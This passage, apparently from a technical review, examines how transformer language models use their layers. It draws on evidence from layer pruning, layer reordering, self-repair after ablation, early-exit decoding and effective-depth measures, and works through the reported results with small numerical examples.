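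The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the stream entering layer l and the stream leaving it, and the average is over all tokens in a text sample. A layer that leaves the stream's direction unchanged scores 0, and one that turns it by 90 degrees scores 1. The method deletes the lowest-scoring layers.

Gromov and colleagues instead look for a block of n consecutive layers. They choose the block with the smallest angular distance between the stream entering it and the stream leaving it, measured at the last token of each text:

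d = (1/π) · arccos( [h(l) · h(l+n)] / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+n)‖) )

The researchers then briefly retrain the shortened model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a step they call "healing". This adjusts a small set of added weights so that the layers on either side of the gap work together again. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens.

A low Block Influence score is weak evidence that a layer does little. In the simplified stream described earlier, where every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, a layer that comes after n others has the score

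BI = 1 − 1 / √(1 + 1/n)

If every layer adds an orthogonal update of the same size, the cosine distance between the next layer's input and output is 0.106 after four layers and 0.008 after 64. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares real models with a null baseline and concludes that this kind of redundancy comes from the architecture, not from a fault in training.

### How many layers a model can lose

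Gromov and colleagues pruned seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat and then fell suddenly to the 25% expected from guessing. It fell after they had removed 45–55% of the layers from the Llama 2 models, about 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models.

Men and colleagues removed 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 55.0 to 52.2 according to their introduction, or to 54.69 according to their results table.

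Both teams found that the last layer was an exception. When Men and colleagues deleted it from Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention part raised perplexity to 7.65, so nearly all the damage came from losing the feed-forward part. They think the feed-forward part is part of the output step, which would make it essential for choosing a word whether or not that choice takes any reasoning.

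Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that removes the deepest layers except the last one, without measuring similarity. It performed much worse than the similarity method before healing, but nearly the same afterward. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch where layers were removed and doesn't teach the model new facts.

But MMLU scores didn't reflect all of the damage. After healing, the models' error in predicting web text rose steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU collapsed. A multiple-choice score can easily stay the same while the model's predictions get worse. If the probability of the correct option falls from 90% to 40% and the other three options get 20% each, the answer still counts as correct, but the loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.92.

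When Men and colleagues removed about 27% of Llama 2 7B's parameters, its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, a test of summarizing news articles, fell from 19.4 to 0.67. The 13B version's XSum score fell less, from 23.5 to 17.6.

### Arithmetic fails sooner

Gromov and colleagues also tested the pruned Llama 2 70B on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Accuracy on both began to fall as soon as they removed any layers. They considered two explanations: late layers might be necessary for complicated computations such as reasoning, or for any task where a model has to write many tokens before answering.

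To tell these apart, they had the pruned models write a chain of thought before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy stayed flat over a wide range of cuts, so they favored the first explanation. But the full model scored about 43% with a chain of thought and 69% without one. The written steps weren't helping even the full model, so this is a weak test of whether pruning damages reasoning that an answer depends on.

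Removing layers hurts performance much more on longer problems. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pruned Qwen3-8B by Block Influence. Its MMLU score declined slowly, but removing one layer made its accuracy collapse on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems that it solves with thousands of tokens of reasoning. Removing a tenth of the layers brought that accuracy near zero. Pruned models often expressed doubt about correct work or repeated the same deduction endlessly, and retraining on up to 10,000 examples didn't restore the lost ability.

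Small error rates compound over long solutions, though. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and any mistake makes it wrong. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time solves about 90% of the problems. If pruning lowers that accuracy to 99%, the model solves only about 37%, even though its accuracy on single steps has dropped by just 0.9 percentage points. The AIME collapse therefore doesn't prove that the missing layer had a special role in reasoning.

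In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking for one-digit answers to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checking only the first token. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially reduced its accuracy on 200 such sums. So pruning damages arithmetic itself, not just the ability to write a long solution. In one word problem, a pruned model correctly set up the multiplication 32 × 6 but gave the result as 364 instead of 192.

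The most sensitive layers were in different places in different models. Arithmetic mistakes became frequent when middle layers were removed from Llama and when later layers were removed from Qwen 2.5 7B. Removing layers also caused coding errors. For example, Qwen often failed to match parentheses without layer 23.

Shrestha and colleagues then retrained all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K solutions written by the full models. The table gives accuracy on new GSM8K problems:

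| Model | Full model | After pruning | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

In a separate experiment, a pruned Llama retrained on general instructions recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests. Retraining doesn't always restore math ability. Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers, scored only 23.9% on GSM8K even after retraining on about 94 billion tokens and some further tuning. Its developers report stronger results after additional training on math and code, so the ability may be recoverable with enough training.

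### Running the layers in a different order

Lad and colleagues swapped only neighboring layers. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged whole stretches of middle layers in Llama 2 7B without retraining the model. They compare the layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom can add a few strokes to a canvas or pass it along.

The researchers left the first and last few layers alone and ran the middle ones in reverse order, in random order or in parallel. In the parallel version, every middle layer received the same input, and the layer after them received the average of their outputs. They also tried skipping the middle layers, or replacing them all with copies of the center one.

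Performance declined gradually in most versions. Averaged over the tests, skipping layers did the most harm, followed by running them in parallel, reversing their order, and randomizing their order. The middle layers could evidently contribute something useful even when their input came from a different layer than usual. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that many layers depend only weakly on the ones before them. Pythia 6.9B's performance suffered more, especially when the order changed.

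Math was again the exception, with GSM8K accuracy falling steeply when the layers ran in parallel. In one answer, the altered model set up every calculation correctly but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. Sun, Pickett and colleagues suggest that some order-dependent reasoning happens within a single forward pass. Multiplication is a plausible example, since a digit in the result can depend on a carry from the digit to its right.

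Two of their other results are harder to interpret. Feeding the average back through the parallel layers several times improved performance, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. This could mean that the layers need one another's results. But the averaging offers a simpler explanation. If f₁ to f_M are the additions that M layers make to an input x, the average of their outputs is

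x + (f₁ + … + f_M) / M

Averaging the contributions of M layers adds only 1/M as much as summing them would. If the contributions change little from one round to the next, it takes about M rounds to add as much as the sum, so the best number of rounds would rise with M even if no layer used another's result.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the center one did the most damage, far more than skipping them. The researchers conclude that the middle layers do different jobs. But their follow-up suggests that the damage came from the repetition itself, which pushed the residual stream away from the states that later layers normally receive. Repeating one layer that many times would do this whatever the other middle layers do.

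### The same layers under different tests

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how much a layer's apparent importance depends on the test. They removed layers at different depths from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two use the probabilities the model assigns to given answers or continuations, and the third lets the model write its answer.

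When models were judged by probability scores, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. When they were judged by written answers, removing middle and late layers also caused large drops. The researchers attribute the difference to multi-step reasoning and consistency over long stretches of text.

Part of the difference could simply come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a pruned model gives the correct letter, B, a probability of 2%, each of the other letters 1%, and an irrelevant word 50%. A test that compares only the probabilities of the four letters counts this as correct, but the model would probably write the irrelevant word if it had to generate an answer. A late layer that only suppressed such words would therefore look useless on the first kind of test, although the model would need it to write the correct letter.

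Song and colleagues found further differences between tasks:

| Test | Scoring | Removals that did the most harm |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Probability | Early layers, up to 30 points |
| Looking up a value by its key | Probability | First few layers, up to 80 points |
| MathQA (multiple-choice math) | Probability | Early and middle layers, up to 6 points |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | Written answer | Layers 6, 23 and 35, among others, more than 50 points in the worst cases |
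| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B, chain of thought | Written answer | Early and middle layers, 60 points or more in the worst cases |

The first three rows are for Llama 3.1 8B. Its HellaSwag results seem to conflict with those of Gromov and colleagues, who found that Llama 2 70B got worse at HellaSwag with any amount of pruning. The two models differ, and removing one layer is a milder change than removing a block of layers.

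In the original LLaMA 7B, retrieval depended on more than the first layers, since removing layer 8 or 10 also hurt the lookup task. Removing certain individual attention heads in layer 8 lowered the score by up to 5 points. For questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer from supplied text, having that text made the model less sensitive to missing layers, especially middle and late ones.

According to the paper's abstract, shallow layers handle knowledge and retrieval, while reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers. The comparison can't fully support this, because the tasks were also scored differently. Retrieval was scored by the model's probabilities, and GSM8K by its written answers. On MathQA, the only math test scored by probability, the damage was small and extended only into the middle layers.

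The GSM8K results don't all point to late layers either, since layer 6 of Qwen3-8B is early in a stack of 36. Removing certain heads in layer 35, the last layer, lowered the score by about 60 points, while removing most of its other heads had little effect. Song and colleagues call the heads that mattered "reasoning heads". But no layer comes after them, so they can only influence the choice of the next token. If they are necessary for writing any coherent text, removing them would ruin a math solution too. Removing the same heads and testing the model on writing without math would help to settle whether they are specific to reasoning.

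In Llama, reasoning depended most on early and middle layers, both in the original model and in a version that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Song and colleagues also swapped one output matrix per layer between the two versions. Putting the original matrix into an early or middle layer of the DeepSeek version lowered scores by up to 6 points, while doing so in later layers had little effect. Replacing the matrices cumulatively over the first few layers lowered scores by up to 40 points. The DeepSeek training seems to have improved reasoning largely by changing roughly the first half of the network.

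### Redundancy in different architectures

The early collapse of the Qwen models in Gromov and colleagues' tests suggested that redundancy differs between model families. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, compared the residual streams at every pair of layers in five newer models. Their score is

RLS = −log₂(average cosine similarity over all pairs of layers)

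A high score means that similarity between layers falls quickly with distance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.149, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.45, and Qwen3-14B scored 0.644, which corresponds to 0.64. Redundancy was concentrated in particular regions of the Llama, OLMo and Mistral models but spread across the depth of the Qwen3 models.

Yun, Kim and colleagues used their method to delete seven layers from each of two models: layers 10 and 22–27 from Llama 3.1 8B, and layers 3, 11, 20 and 29–32 from Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests fell by about 11 points in both. The researchers caution that similar streams don't imply that two layers do the same job, and they didn't test multi-step math.

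The best layers to delete also depend on what the model should still be able to do. In the same Llama model, an older method chose layers 8–12, 25 and 26, which kept perplexity lower (18.6 instead of 42.0) but gave lower average accuracy (49.4% instead of 57.2%). Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* that the calibration setup used to choose layers affects which ones seem dispensable, and they argue against treating redundancy as a fixed property of a network. The similarity method was more stable, choosing the same layers with two text collections and several sample sizes.

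In mixture-of-experts models, researchers can remove part of a layer instead of all of it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) did this with OLMoE, a 16-layer model that uses eight experts per layer for each token. Removing seven of the eight raised the average loss by less than 0.083 in the early and middle layers tested. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 and removing seven by 0.431. In a Qwen model from the same study, the effect was not concentrated at the end, so the last layer may not be especially important in every model for this kind of removal.

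### Compensation by later layers

A model can also keep working after losing a part that it was using, because the output of later parts changes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output from another prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer than before, partly making up for the loss. Some feed-forward layers that had been lowering the correct answer's score also lowered it less.

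The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance: how much its output directly raises the logit of the top answer, and how far that logit falls when they disable the layer. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct effect, since disabling a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it. For most prompts and layers the fall was smaller, and the two measures agreed well only in the late layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect, called "self-repair", for individual attention heads in several models and on ordinary training text, though it was noisy and incomplete.

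Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later parts behave the same way before and after the damage, although the name suggests that a backup switches on. Suppose a head adds 4 to the correct answer's logit and a later neuron always subtracts half of what the head adds, for a net effect of +2. Deleting the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 4, even though no backup has switched on.

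To test this, they weakened a signal in steps instead of deleting it. In four models that judged statements true or false, they first found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons and measured what later components contributed:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with it reversed. E is the later component's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the strength of the component's response to it. E followed a nearly straight line as λ changed, whereas it should stay flat and then rise if a backup switched on only after a failure. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words for truth and falsity, so these proportions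 don't apply to a whole model.

A layer may contribute a lot even if removing it barely hurts performance, because later layers can compensate. Two layers may also be able to do the same job, so removing either one alone has little effect. Compensation is a less plausible explanation for late layers than for middle ones, because fewer layers come after a late layer. If a model does well on a test without its late layers, they probably weren't essential for that test.

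### Unfamiliar inputs after removal

The damage from removing a layer is just as easy to misread, because the removal also changes the input to every later layer. *Prune&Comp* (2025) found that removing any layer leaves the residual stream at the wrong magnitude for the next one, and it corrects this with a single scaling factor. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) rescales each coordinate separately, which lowers perplexity without restoring any of the removed layers' more complicated computation.

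Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, fill the gap with one matrix, W, chosen to make

h(l) · W ≈ h(l+n)

for a small sample of text, where n is the number of missing layers. Removing one block of seven layers from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests from 67.8% to 42.6%. The matrix raised it to 60.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss with no retraining.

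This doesn't prove that 70% of the damage came from unfamiliar inputs, because the matrix may also do some of the missing layers' useful work. But a single matrix can't carry out a series of nonlinear steps, so most of the loss on these tests didn't come from removing a long chain of reasoning within the seven layers.

Unfamiliar inputs are a less convincing explanation for the lasting damage to arithmetic. When Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of the pruned Llama, the remaining layers could adapt to their new inputs, yet GSM8K accuracy recovered only to 51.5%. More training data might have closed more of the gap, but the missing layers probably did something that the others couldn't easily replace. This may not have been high-level reasoning, since pruned models often set up a problem correctly and then got a multiplication wrong. In Llama, one-digit sums suffered most from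 the loss of layers near the middle, so the missing function wasn't confined to the last layers.

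## What stopping early shows about easy and hard words

Unlike pruning, which removes the same layers for every token, early exit lets the model skip the remaining layers for a single token once an intermediate prediction looks reliable. Early-exit experiments show that many tokens don't need the last layers for the model to reach its top choice. They are much weaker evidence about why the other tokens need more layers, and so about whether the top layers are for difficult thinking, as they would seem to be if only difficult words used them.

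### How a model decides when to stop

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, introduced CALM, the method that later work builds on. After each layer l, the model decodes a prediction, computes a confidence score c(l) and compares it with a threshold λ. It outputs the top token at the first layer where

c(l) ≥ λ

and runs the whole stack if no layer passes.

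Schuster and colleagues tried three scores. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the two leading tokens, so 70% against 20% gives 0.5. The second is the cosine similarity between the states before and after a layer, which assumes that if one layer barely changes the state, later layers won't change it much either. The third comes from a small classifier they trained to predict whether the current top token will match the final one.

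The probability gap saved the most layers, but it requires multiplying by the whole output matrix after every layer. On a news summarization test, this more than doubled the total arithmetic. The model still ran faster because it could start on the next layer while scoring the previous one.

### The states that the model never computes

If a token stops at layer 10, it has no state at layer 20. A later token that runs to layer 20 needs that state, because attention at each layer reads from the same layer in every earlier token.

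CALM copies the state from the exit layer into all the skipped layers, and each of them prepares the copy for attention with its own weights. In a test where every token exited at the first layer whose prediction matched the final layer's, the summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with human-written ones, against 38.32 for the full model. When the researchers instead copied the vectors that the exit layer had prepared for attention, the score fell to 23.02. Later layers can apparently work from an earlier layer's state, as long as each processes it with its own weights.

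*River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) compared copying with three other remedies on Llama 3.2 1B: recomputing the missing states when a later token needs them, hiding the affected tokens from the layers they skipped, and forbidding any token to exit later than the one before it. Each option reduced accuracy, lost much of the time saved, or restricted when tokens could exit. According to *FlexEE* (2026), devices that keep part of the model in slower memory must also still load the skipped layers to process the copy.

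Shen and Zou's method sends tokens that exit early through compressed, 4-bit copies of the remaining layers, which made generation 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast. This speedup isn't evidence that those tokens could do without the later layers, because they still pass through a less precise version of each one.

### Matching the final word, stopping, and keeping the answer intact

It is easy to confuse three quantities: the earliest layer whose top guess matches the final one, the layer at which a confidence rule stops, and the layer at which stopping leaves the whole answer intact. CALM's results show how far apart they can be. Schuster and colleagues used a T5 model with eight layers in its decoder, the half that writes the output. They set each threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the average difference between the early-exit output and the full model's stayed below a chosen limit, on a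 scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average number of decoder layers per token:

| | News summaries | English–French translation | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest match, known only in hindsight | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Confidence rule, difference up to 0.1 | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Confidence rule, difference up to 0.25 | 2.62 | 1.76 | 1.03 |

In the summaries, the model had usually found its word after one or two layers, but the stricter rule kept it running for about four more until the score was high enough. Those extra layers were due to the strictness of the rule rather than the difficulty of finding the word. On the questions, the looser rule used fewer layers than the hindsight figure. It probably stopped some tokens before their top guess matched the final layer's, but the answers stayed similar enough. The speedups reached about three times.

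Even in hindsight, the layer at which a model could have stopped depends on whether its top guess must keep matching the final output in every later layer. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) read the next-token guess from every layer of Llama 1 7B as it completed a Python function. At one position, "range" was the top guess as early as layer 7, lost the lead between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. The tokens in this example needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so knowing in advance where to stop would have saved only about a quarter of the computation.

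LayerSkip also shows that early exit can match the full model on most tokens and still produce a poor answer. The method uses early exit only to draft several tokens at a time. The remaining layers then check the whole draft in one pass, correct it at the first disagreement and fill in the missing states. In one test, Llama 2 7B, which Elhoushi and colleagues had trained further for early exit, drafted news summaries with its first 8 layers. The full model accepted 69% of the drafted tokens, but without the check the summaries scored only 0.012 on a measure of shared word pairs, compared with 0.079 for ordinary generation. With the check, they scored 0.078 and took a little over half the time of ordinary generation. Across models and tasks, generation with checking was 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast as ordinary generation.

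*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) found an even clearer gap in three models without any special training. Kaplan fitted a readout similar to the tuned lens at each model's middle layer, and let a token exit there if the readout gave its best guess a high enough probability. Each model solved all 60 arithmetic word problems when it ran in full. With a probability threshold of 0.7, the three models solved 10, 12 and 28.

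Qwen 2.5 7B was the model that solved 12, and 87% of its early guesses were tokens the full model might plausibly have chosen. A solution has about 200 tokens, and perhaps five of them contain the answer, so getting all five wrong lowers a token-by-token score by only 2.5 points. One problem was to find the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. The early-exit model wrote a sensible-looking introduction and then gave the distance as 1,000 miles.

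Bad guesses also make later guesses worse because they become part of the context. When Kaplan generated every token from a smaller model's middle layer, the text stayed coherent for only about eight tokens.

### What changes after the top word settles

Researchers call a prediction saturated once its top token stays the same through all the remaining layers. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues extended the idea to lower ranks in *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024). In the largest version of GPT-2, the top token usually settled first, then the second, then the third. In one example, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

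They propose that the model works on one rank at a time and moves to the next when a token settles. A simple classifier identified the rank the model was supposedly working on from its internal state with 91% accuracy, where chance was 20%. But the ordering also appeared, less strongly, in a copy of the model with random weights, where the classifier reached 86% accuracy and chance was 33%. A random network hasn't learned to choose words, so the order in which ranks settle can't by itself be a sign of reasoning.

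The spacing of the scores may be enough to explain why the top word tends to settle first, even if the layers treat every word alike. The highest of many scores tends to lead the second by more than the second leads the third. Suppose three words have logits of 9, 7 and 6.6, and the last layers lower the second by 0.3 and raise the third by 0.3. The second and third words swap places, while the first stays where it is.

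Layers after saturation can still affect the text. Suppose they raise the top word's probability from 40% to 90%. A program that always picks the top word will write the same word either way, but one that samples from the probabilities will pick a different word 10% of the time instead of 60%.

### Why newer models seem to exit later

In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Llama 2 to Llama 4, Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They let a token exit once its logits were similar enough to the final ones, a comparison that required running the whole model first. With thresholds that lowered accuracy by at most about five points, the models skipped between 0% and 7.3% of their layers. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B skipped 4.7% and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%.

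Wei and colleagues call these figures an upper bound on what early exit can save, but their condition is stricter than necessary, because two sets of logits can differ a lot and still have the same top token. They also decoded the middle layers with the plain logit lens. In Kaplan's tests on a small Qwen 2.5 model, direct decoding at the middle layer gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, while a fitted matrix gave one 61–78% of the time. Shen and Zou used trained exit layers on Llama 3.2 1B and estimated that exiting at the earliest match could make the model 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K, with a 6% drop in accuracy. That estimate leaves out the time needed to handle the missing states and to decide when to stop.

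The results of Wei and colleagues are therefore good evidence that the final output matrix decodes the middle layers of newer models poorly, but weaker evidence that those layers haven't yet computed the next word.

A strict similarity test can make early exit meaningless. Jaber and Jaber (2026) report in *TIDE* that 98–99% of tokens "exit early" while a DeepSeek reasoning model solves a math problem, but these tokens exit at layer 31, the last of 32 layers numbered from 0. In a separate test with 16 prompts, exactly 16 of 322 tokens exited sooner, at layer 11. Qwen3 8B also had 16 earlier exits at a looser setting. These may be the first token of each prompt, which often has an unusually large vector. TIDE runs every layer and only chooses which one to decode.

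The savings from skipping layers appear modest for long written reasoning. *What Layers When* (2025) describes trained gates that let tokens skip individual layers. On long reasoning tasks, these gates saved up to 15% of the computation while keeping more than 90% of the original accuracy. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) applies a measure called the deep-thinking ratio to reasoning traces. This measure builds on early-exit research but doesn't skip any layers.

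Some recent papers use "early exit" to mean ending a chain of thought when further writing seems pointless. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) cut tokens by 26.2% on average without losing accuracy, and *LYNX* (2025) considers stopping only at words such as "wait". Each remaining token still goes through every layer, so these savings don't show how many layers a token needs.

### How training moves the exit

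Elhoushi and colleagues train models to exit early by skipping layers at random during training, late ones more often than early ones, and by penalizing wrong predictions at intermediate layers as well as the last. In Llama 2 7B, this lowered the perplexity of the middle layer's predictions on Wikipedia text from 1,900 to 8.12, while the last layer's stayed at about 4.3. Part of the improvement must come from the output matrix learning to decode middle layers.

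Accuracy on complete tasks can change just as much. Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model to turn users' requests into structured commands. With ordinary training, it got none of them exactly right when it exited early. With their method, it got 77% right at layer 12, though its accuracy at the last layer fell by three points. The requests were no easier than before, so a token's exit depth reflects how the model was trained as well as how hard the token is. CALM's low figures also come from a model that Schuster and colleagues had trained to predict from every layer.

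The later layers still mattered after LayerSkip training, though. On questions that required recalling facts, the trained Llama 2 7B got 4% right when it answered from the middle layer and 23% when it answered from the last.

Ordinary training, by contrast, tends to shift good predictions toward later layers. As Elhoushi and colleagues trained a small model on more text, its final predictions improved while those from its middle layer got much worse. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B, predictions matched the final output at a later layer than in the base version. The same question can therefore seem "deeper" after more training.

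### What a late exit can mean

Kaplan's comparison of different kinds of text is hard to reconcile with the idea that late exits indicate reasoning. For each kind, Kaplan set the threshold so that 90% of early guesses would be acceptable under the full model. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 96% of tokens could then exit at the middle layer in arithmetic word problems, 22% in explanations of everyday topics in English, and 8% in explanations of the same topics in Chinese.

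Explanations of the seasons exited later in Chinese than in English, and arithmetic exited earliest, which would not be expected if late exits meant reasoning. The formulaic wording around the sums probably explains the early exits in arithmetic. The later exits in Chinese fit the finding of Wendler and colleagues that words of a particular language emerge in late layers, although no native speaker checked Kaplan's Chinese prompts.

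A model may also run more layers because several continuations are equally good. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a concert that was "wonderful and long" or "long and wonderful". If the two adjectives have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.44, the gap is only 0.01 and the model runs all its layers, though either word would do.

Poor calibration has the same effect. A readout that gives 60% confidence to guesses that are nearly always right will keep the model running unnecessarily. The thresholds that met Kaplan's 90% standard ranged from 0.30 for arithmetic to 0.98 for Chinese, so the same confidence score can be much more reliable in some texts than in others.

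Rare words may settle late because early layers already favor common ones, which could also explain why function words match early more often in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. But frequency doesn't explain every case. In the LayerSkip example, the "for" that opens a loop needed all 32 layers. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicted "artist" at two places in one passage, settling on it at layer 25 in one and layer 40 in the other. Something in the context caused the difference, but we can't tell from the layer numbers alone whether it was a harder inference, another word that was almost as likely, or a state that the lens couldn't read.

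Early exits are ambiguous too. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly and stop for each token when its state stops changing. In a model trained on simple children's stories, numerals took the most passes. In another trained on educational web pages, numerals averaged 3.81 passes and words 4.25. The researchers suggest that numbers on web pages are often isolated figures that the model can't work out with more passes. The two models also differed in scale, so the training text may not be the only cause of the difference. If the explanation is right, some tokens stop early because more computation wouldn't help, even if they are hard to predict.

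## Whether harder problems use more layers

Csordás and colleagues looked for greater use of later layers on harder problems and found none. If late layers do the hard reasoning, a model should rely on them more for a competition problem than for an easy sum. The researchers expected this difference because a layer can combine the results of two smaller calculations only after earlier layers have finished them, so problems with more steps should push work toward later layers.

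### The depth score

The researchers used questions from MATH, which contains competition problems sorted into levels of difficulty, and MQuAKE, which contains questions that chain together a known number of facts, or hops. For example, naming the capital of the country where an author was born takes two hops, one to find the country and one to find its capital. The researchers took 20 random examples for each MATH level and each number of hops.

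The depth score builds on their test of how skipping a layer changes what later layers add at later tokens. The average change over those later layers is the skipped layer's effect, e(l), and the score is

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

The quantity d is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its effect. Suppose layers 1 to 4 of a four-layer model have effects of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The weighted sum of the layer numbers is 4 and the effects add up to 2, so d is 4 divided by 2, or 2. If a harder problem raised the last layer's effect to 0.8, d would rise to about 2.5.

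The score did not increase with the problem's difficulty level or number of hops in the Llama 3.1 models or in any of the three Qwen 3 models, including Qwen 3 32B, which seems to use all its layers.

On the same two sets of questions, Kapl and colleagues' depth-grown models scored higher on this measure than ordinary models did, especially on math, so the flat result isn't due to a measure that never changes.

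But an average layer number can show a shift toward later layers and still miss some other kinds of adaptation. If a hard problem doubled all four effects in the example, d would still be 2. It would also stay at 2 if the model used a wider range of layers on a hard problem, starting work earlier and finishing later by the same amount. The score also leaves out any work that affects only the current token.

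### Erasing a token's information

A second test, residual erasure, shows up to which layer the model's predictions depend on the information stored at a particular token. Csordás and colleagues replaced only that token's residual stream, at one layer, with an average over many GSM8K examples and positions. They recorded the largest change in the probabilities at any answer token.

If a model computed 3 + 5 + 2 + 4 from left to right, using a few layers for each addition, it would need the 4 until a later layer than the 3. In the Llama models, however, all the tokens in an arithmetic problem mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and erasing them after that had little effect. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but again there was no sign that the second half of the network did useful work. Qwen 3 models needed the tokens until later layers, but they needed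 the tokens for the last steps of a problem no later than those for the first.

Erasure only shows how many layers into the model other tokens still use information from a position, not when the calculation ends. Once attention has copied all four numbers to the last token, erasing the originals changes nothing, even if adding them takes another 20 layers. The results therefore show that the Llama models had collected the numbers by about the middle layer, but they are weaker evidence that the models had added them by then.

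Training can produce the pattern that Csordás and colleagues expected. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and all of the models used more layers for deeper calculations. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, and in models that weren't also trained to predict the question. The evidence comes from manually inspecting only four examples. Fine-tuning the existing model Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic had a much smaller effect. The model's later layers seemed to matter more overall, but in individual examples the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer.

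### Three estimates for the same model

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to 12 models based on Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared ordinary models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on long chains of thought. To test the effect of difficulty, they compared results on HellaSwag, GSM8K and the AIME 2024 competition problems.

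They estimated effective depth in three ways. One estimate is the layer where the cosine between a layer's contribution and the residual stream turns from negative to positive, which they interpret as the change from building features to strengthening them. The other two use the logit lens. One takes the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the other takes the first layer where the overlap between the two top-five lists exceeds 0.3. To compare models of different sizes, they counted layers from 0 and computed

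ratio = (effective depth + 1) / number of layers

For the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B, which has 64 layers, the ratios were:

| Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine turns positive | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| KL divergence below half its maximum | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Top-five overlap above 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

On GSM8K, the model finishes building features after 73%, 91% or 94% of its layers, depending on the definition, which leaves 17, 6 or 4 layers for refinement. The effect of difficulty also depends on the measure. The cosine estimate is three layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, while the KL estimate is three layers earlier.

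Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use more layers for harder tasks. Their figures mostly support this, although the cosine estimate rises in all three 14B models, from layer 26 or 27 on HellaSwag to between 30 and 32 on the math problems. The overlap estimate doesn't change in those models, so the 14B results aren't good evidence for or against adaptation to harder tasks.

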